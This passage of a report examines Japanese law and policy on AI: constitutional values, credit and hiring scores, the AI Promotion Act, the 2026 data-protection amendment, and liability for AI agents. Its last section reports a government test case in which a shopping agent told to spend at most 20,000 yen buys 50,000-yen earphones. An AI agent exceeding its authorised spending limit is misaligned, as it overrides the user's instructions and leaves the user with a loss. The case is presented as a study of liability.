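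He then distinguished trust in a system from a fiduciary relationship. He agreed with Toriumi that trust may be all a system needs, but thought that in some situations people might still need a human being at the very end. He also asked whether professionals really meet that need, which is a fair question to put to Kim. A doctor who looks at the screen throughout an appointment has the right legal duties but may give the patient little of what Kim values.

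Toriumi's approach would meet much of what the mother who has lost her benefit needs. She needs a correct decision and a clear explanation, and a good system might provide both more reliably than a tired clerk. She may also want somebody to notice that her circumstances are unusual and take responsibility for making an exception. A face on a screen can express sympathy, but it cannot be held accountable for the decision. The clerk, however, is not her lawyer and must also protect public money, so she needs accountability from the clerk more than loyalty. Kim's examples from medicine and law do not show that every official decision requires a fiduciary.

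The preference for a machine also depends on what happens to the data. An embarrassed patient may speak more freely to a device that keeps no records. If the device sends the conversation to a company, the patient has avoided telling one doctor, but unknown people or systems can use the information later.

### AI as an occasion to improve democracy

Shishido said that both sides scold him. At the government's advisory council on local government, members suspect him of wanting to destroy local autonomy with AI. At meetings on digital reform, people expect him to hold things up by saying that local authorities cannot cope. He thinks the debate on AI can shake up settled arrangements and so help improve democracy and the rule of law. He contrasted this with the view of people who want Japan to complete the project of Western modernity first and oppose AI because it would interrupt that work.

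Shishido does not expect a quick answer to what a human being is. In the meantime, he would look at how governments and companies have actually run society, since constitutions were written to regulate such power. He would ask whether AI improves public services and whether it can help citizens make better decisions together. One could also imagine a democracy that uses AI well and work backwards to see what parliamentary democracy has been missing. He noted that democratic values have changed before, with the growth of the welfare state and of data privacy.

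Shishido told the council that Japanese statutes often leave much unspecified, and that he wanted officials to keep learning how to use them well. In December he asked that digital technology be used to make parliament and elections more transparent.

Decisions about benefits could be a good test of this hope. To automate a decision, an authority may have to write down criteria that its staff have applied by habit, and residents could then argue about them. If the system instead learns from thousands of past decisions, the authority may keep the old habits without anyone stating them.

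Nakajima also raised the problem that the public has almost no say in how companies design search engines or AI. Toriumi replied that voters have some influence through politicians, who can regulate these companies. Residents can vote out a mayor who buys a bad system, but they depend largely on national legislation to change how companies build such systems.

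## From constitutional values to legislation, 2024 to 2026

On 2 August 2024 the Japanese government opened a study group on whether AI needed new legislation. According to Jiji Press's *AI法規制で初会合* (2024), the group's main subject was regulation of the companies that develop generative AI. Shishido gave the group his opinion on 23 August in a short set of slides.

### A harm that nobody notices

Most of the risks in Shishido's slides were familiar by then: AI is hard to predict and control, a few firms may dominate the market for foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other companies build), and generative AI can spread false information. But he also warned that the use of AI may damage social values, such as respect for the individual or for personality, without anyone noticing. The slides are in note form and give no example. They also do not cite Article 13 of the Constitution,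 although that article's first sentence protects respect for the individual.

Legal remedies mostly depend on somebody complaining. To win damages under Article 709 of the Civil Code, a claimant must show that someone deliberately or carelessly infringed a right or protected interest and so caused a loss. A woman whose bank offers her worse terms because of a score may not know the score exists. If she finds out, she will struggle to prove a loss without seeing how the bank treated similar customers.

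Lawsuits are even less useful against a gradual change in what people accept. If every employer ranks applicants by their predicted behaviour, applicants may come to think this normal and stop feeling wronged. Disclosing their scores to them would make little difference. Shishido writes of damage to "values", which suggests he had in mind this kind of loss as well as injuries to particular people.

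On 29 October 2026 he and Kyoko Ishida of Waseda University proposed a partial answer to a panel of the Consumer Commission, a government advisory body. According to 日本時事新聞's *消費者団体にもAIを* (2026), they suggested that consumer centres and consumer groups use AI to analyse complaints and alert the authorities. A centre with many complaints may find a pattern that no single customer could see, but people who have not noticed a harm do not complain about it. The panel's secretariat addressed this problem on 26 November in a draft outline of the panel's report. According to 日本時事新聞, the outline called for safeguards in advance that do not depend on people recognising the harm.

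### Duties for developers, providers, users and the state

In the 2024 slides, Shishido wants a suitable mixture of hard law (binding statutes) and soft law (guidelines and codes). He says hard law need not hold back innovation, because much depends on its content and on how officials apply it. A vague or badly designed guideline can do more damage, since it leaves companies unsure what is expected of them.

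He doubts that a single "AI law" is the right approach. He would rather imagine concrete situations in which AI could cause harm and then divide the duties among those involved. Where the danger comes from a particular use, the government could add AI rules to the statutes that already govern that industry or public service. Officials would then keep checking, sector by sector, whether the rules work and whether they are too strict or too lax.

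Fujii, Tsunoda, Gen and colleagues (2024), in *AIのリスクと国内法令の適用関係*, a survey by the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, found existing Japanese statutes that could deal with AI risks in copyright, privacy, misinformation, manipulation of opinion and competition. Discrimination is not among those areas, which is a worrying omission for people who receive low scores from AI systems.

To see what the division of duties would mean, suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank relies on a credit score from a specialist company, which built its system on another firm's foundation model. NIBEN Frontier points out that inherited prejudice is a danger in lending as well as hiring.

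| Party | Role in Shishido's scheme | What it would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the foundation model | Developer | Enough information and explanation for the other two companies to follow their own rules |
| Scoring company | Provider | Identifying, assessing and dealing with risks, such as prejudice in the training data |
| Bank | User | Responsible use of AI towards the applicant, possibly backed by civil or criminal liability |
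| Government | Regulator, and sometimes user | Consistent rules, repeated review, and principles for its own use of AI |

Shishido wants further regulation, such as AI audits, for general-purpose systems and digital platforms because they create systemic risk, meaning that a fault in one system can spread through everything that depends on it. A credit score that most banks used would raise the same concern, though he does not mention credit scores here.

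The applicant has no role in this scheme. The developer passes information to the scoring company, which passes it to the bank, and nothing in the slides requires the bank to give her any of it. Her claim would be against the bank, and its strength would depend on whether legislators backed responsible use with legal liability. Shishido recommends only that they consider doing so.

Private law might fill the gap. Nozomi Yamada (2026), in *個人情報保護の私法的基礎に関する序論的考察（4・完）*, argues that data protection should protect a person's position in relation to others, meaning how they perceive, assess and classify her and what opportunities she gets as a result. On this account, anyone whose handling of data affects that position owes her duties that a privacy policy cannot exclude. Courts could enforce these duties through tort law or, where there is a contract, the principle of good faith. The applicant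 could then also sue the scoring company, even though she has no contract with it. Yamada also wants people to help shape the rules and risk controls, in addition to being able to object afterwards. This is still a theory, and Yamada accepts that Japanese law has no general duty covering the design stage.

The state has its own duties whenever it uses AI, and it could also influence other users through what it buys. Public procurement accounts for 10 to 15 per cent of GDP in OECD countries, according to Kudo's *「政府によるAIの適正な調達と利用」に関する政策動向* (2024), a presentation to the same study group. If authorities bought only systems whose results their staff could explain, they would help the mother who was refused a benefit, and this would not require a new statute.

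### The case for a general law

The European Union did choose a general law. In *EU の AI 規則案とデジタル立憲主義* (2023), Kento Yamamoto of the University of Kitakyushu (not Tatsuhiko Yamamoto) connects it with "digital constitutionalism", described there as an umbrella term for the view that constitutional values should govern digital space, including the private companies that hold power there. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act banned some uses of AI, set strict conditions for "high-risk" ones and required transparency for others. Kento Yamamoto finds that constitutional values influenced which systems the drafters regulated most strictly.

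Digital constitutionalism can work through legislation, without courts applying a constitution directly to companies. The Australian scholar Nicolas Suzor, for example, wants constitutional principles to guide legislators when they write laws that limit private power. This approach would suit Japan, where the doctrine of indirect effect already relies on ordinary law for this.

Europe's history is also a reason not to wait. Yamamoto draws on Giovanni De Gregorio, who describes how the EU largely left internet companies to regulate themselves until the mid-2000s. Legislators did little for years, and the platforms became powerful enough to restrict people's basic rights. The EU's Court of Justice responded first, for instance by recognising a "right to be forgotten" in a case against Google.

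A general law would help the loan applicant directly. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Once the relevant provisions apply, a person will have the right to an explanation from whoever used such a system to make a decision that significantly affected her. Shishido's scheme does not guarantee this right.

Shishido's slides do not name the EU's AI Act, but their argument applies to laws of this kind. He says society is still at an early stage of using AI and finding its problems, so regulation can hardly avoid being too strict or too lax. The European experience partly supports him, since the 2021 draft had no separate chapter on general-purpose models and legislators had to add one before adopting the Act. AI use is also still low in parts of the Japanese economy. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) puts generative AI use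 at 8.9 per cent in medicine, nursing care and welfare and 12.4 per cent in logistics and transport.

The reply is more convincing against a list of dangerous systems than against procedural rights. Legislators do not need to foresee how a model will work to decide that applicants should get reasons and a chance to answer them. Scoring was also a known problem by 2024, since the Rikunabi scandal had broken five years earlier. Rules built into existing statutes protect people only where a suitable statute exists. Banks already have a supervisor and detailed regulations, but employers have had wide freedom to choose between applicants since *Mitsubishi Jushi*, so an AI rule on hiring would have much less existing law to build on.

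Shishido does accept that some risks of foundation models and generative AI recur across many uses and may need common rules. He also asked for an explicit commitment to the G7's 2023 statement on digital governance, which lists fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and human rights among the values to follow.

Shishido went further in *第8回デジタル行財政改革会議における意見* (November 2024), where he called a policy on the use of AI by national and local authorities urgent, partly so that Japan could join the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Japan signed the convention in February 2025. Article 14 requires member states to ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions in which AI played a substantial part, at least where the system may significantly affect human rights. The convention leaves each state some choice over how to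 deal with private companies, but full membership would still bring Japan closer to the rights-based approach than the 2024 slides do.

### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came into force on 4 June. Nakayama's *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025) describes the Act's purpose as responding to the risks of AI while promoting research and use. Most of its duties fall on the state, which must adopt a basic plan, prepare guidelines in line with international norms and investigate cases where improper use of AI has infringed people's rights or interests. The state can then give companies guidance and advice. Companies that use AI must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalties for refusing.

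The Act gives individuals no rights, so the loan applicant cannot use it to get an explanation, correct her score or claim compensation. It treats members of the public mainly as people who should learn about AI. In a Cabinet Office drafting note from January 2025, a reviewer asked about draft Articles 8 and 15, which dealt with "understanding and interest" in the promotion of AI research. The reviewer thought the aim for ordinary people was surely to interest them in the technology itself.

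Although this is a general law on AI, it requires so little of companies that it largely avoids the danger of being too strict. It also leaves room for rules in sectoral statutes, as Shishido wanted. But it does not divide enforceable duties among developers, providers and users, and it does not require audits. The power to investigate infringements comes closest to addressing his worry about unnoticed harm, since officials can act without waiting for a lawsuit, though they would still have to learn of the case.

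Shishido had also asked for a central body to sort out AI problems across government, and he thought a capable organisation mattered more than the content of the rules. The Act created a headquarters led by the prime minister. Yet in October 2026, experts on a new government council for AI and digital reform were still asking who was in charge of regulation, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026). The government has also begun reviewing the Act, and the newspaper reports plans for a working group to discuss amendments.

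### Consent and statistics in the 2026 data protection amendment

The APPI binds companies and has a regulator to enforce it, so it was a natural place for a rule on scoring. The cabinet approved a bill to amend it on 7 April 2026. The Diet passed the bill on 10 July, according to PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026), and the government promulgated it a week later. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe notes in *個人情報保護法ニュースNo22* (2026) that some provisions, including penalties, take effect on 17 January 2027.

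Until this amendment, collecting sensitive data, such as a medical or criminal history, required consent even if the data were already online. In June 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI not to collect such data without consent. Developers who gather billions of web pages cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned in them for consent.

The amendment makes an exception for "compiling statistics and the like". In *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*, Watanabe, Koshida, Iwata and colleagues (2026) explain that the bill defined this as analysing a large body of information to find general tendencies, with a result that is not information about an individual. A business may acquire already public sensitive data for this purpose without consent, as long as it publishes its name and what it is doing and keeps the notice up to date.

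A business may also give personal data to another company for the same purpose. Both companies must publish the arrangement and record it in a written agreement, and the recipient generally may not pass the data on or use it for anything else. A company that breaks these limits may have to pay a fine based on what it gained. The lawyers think the exception probably covers the initial training of a large language model.

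The exception was the main point of dispute in the Diet. Watanabe explains in a newsletter on the debates that the exception can cover medical histories with names and addresses. Each house attached fourteen requests to the government, and 三宅法律事務所 expects these requests to shape the Commission's detailed rules (*個人情報保護法ニュースNo21*, 2026).

This system replaces consent with public notice and strict limits on purpose, which resembles the structural safeguards that Shishido preferred in 2017. But he was then discussing outlying information such as names and addresses, and a medical history is much closer to the core of a person's life. His November 2024 opinion is a better guide to his view of data policy. He asked officials to study why companies had made so little use of data they were legally free to use, and to consider rules that would promote its use. He also wanted any such use to serve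 "freedom through data", with arrangements for finding and reducing risks.

The exception does not authorise profiling. Watanabe and colleagues say that scores and recommendations for particular people may fall outside it. They also think a company would probably break the rules by using data collected for general training to build a model for credit decisions or screening job applicants. The case is harder if a company announces from the start that it will study general patterns of loan default, because its findings would concern no individual until a bank applied them to one. The Commission must decide by regulation which analyses carry little enough risk to qualify, and loan-default studies would be a good case for it to address.

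A bank can still score the applicant using data it obtained in the ordinary way. The lawyers list changes on contractors' duties, biometric data and the protection of children under 16, among others, but no rule on profiling as such. The amendment therefore does nothing to secure the freedom from data that Shishido described in 2022.

### Contracts made by AI agents

A government panel that first met on 24 November 2026 is considering who should be responsible when an AI agent makes a contract or causes a loss. Shishido is one of the panel's twelve members. According to 日本時事新聞, the secretariat proposed a test case in which a customer tells a shopping agent to buy one pair of earphones for no more than 20,000 yen and authorizes it to pay. The agent orders a pair for 50,000 yen, and the shop accepts the order.

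If a human assistant had done this, the law of agency would be a starting point. Under Article 110 of the Civil Code, an agent who exceeds their authority may still bind the customer if the other party had good reason to believe the agent was authorized. The shop could argue that an order with valid payment gave it such a reason. But an AI cannot hold rights or duties, so it is unclear whose intention formed the contract. Shishido's 2023 suggestion to build on agency law faces the same difficulty.

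In the secretariat's examples of possible duties, the developer of the ordering function should design it properly, the company offering the agent should explain it and design the service well, and the customer should control the agent's permissions and check purchases. This is close to Shishido's division of duties, although the secretariat's papers are not evidence of his own view. The secretariat did not say who should pay for the earphones, but it assumed that humans bear final responsibility and aimed to prevent a "responsibility gap" in which nobody is liable. Possible measures include activity logs, insurance and accident investigations.

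The secretariat wants the government to discuss these problems before specific services appear. Working through a concrete case is the method Shishido recommended, though doing so this early may seem at odds with his doubts about early regulation. The loan applicant may never learn that a score counted against her, whereas the customer knows from her 50,000 yen bill that something has gone wrong.

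The panel also received draft principles for reforming regulation. One that could help the applicant is that services should let people know when AI is involved and let them ask for a human response or a remedy if they need one. Another part of the draft favours using AI wherever it has proved at least as accurate and safe as people, which would make such requests more important. The government planned to settle the principles in December 2026 and to continue the work on liability into 2027. The principles would guide officials who revise regulations but would not give the applicant a claim against her bank.
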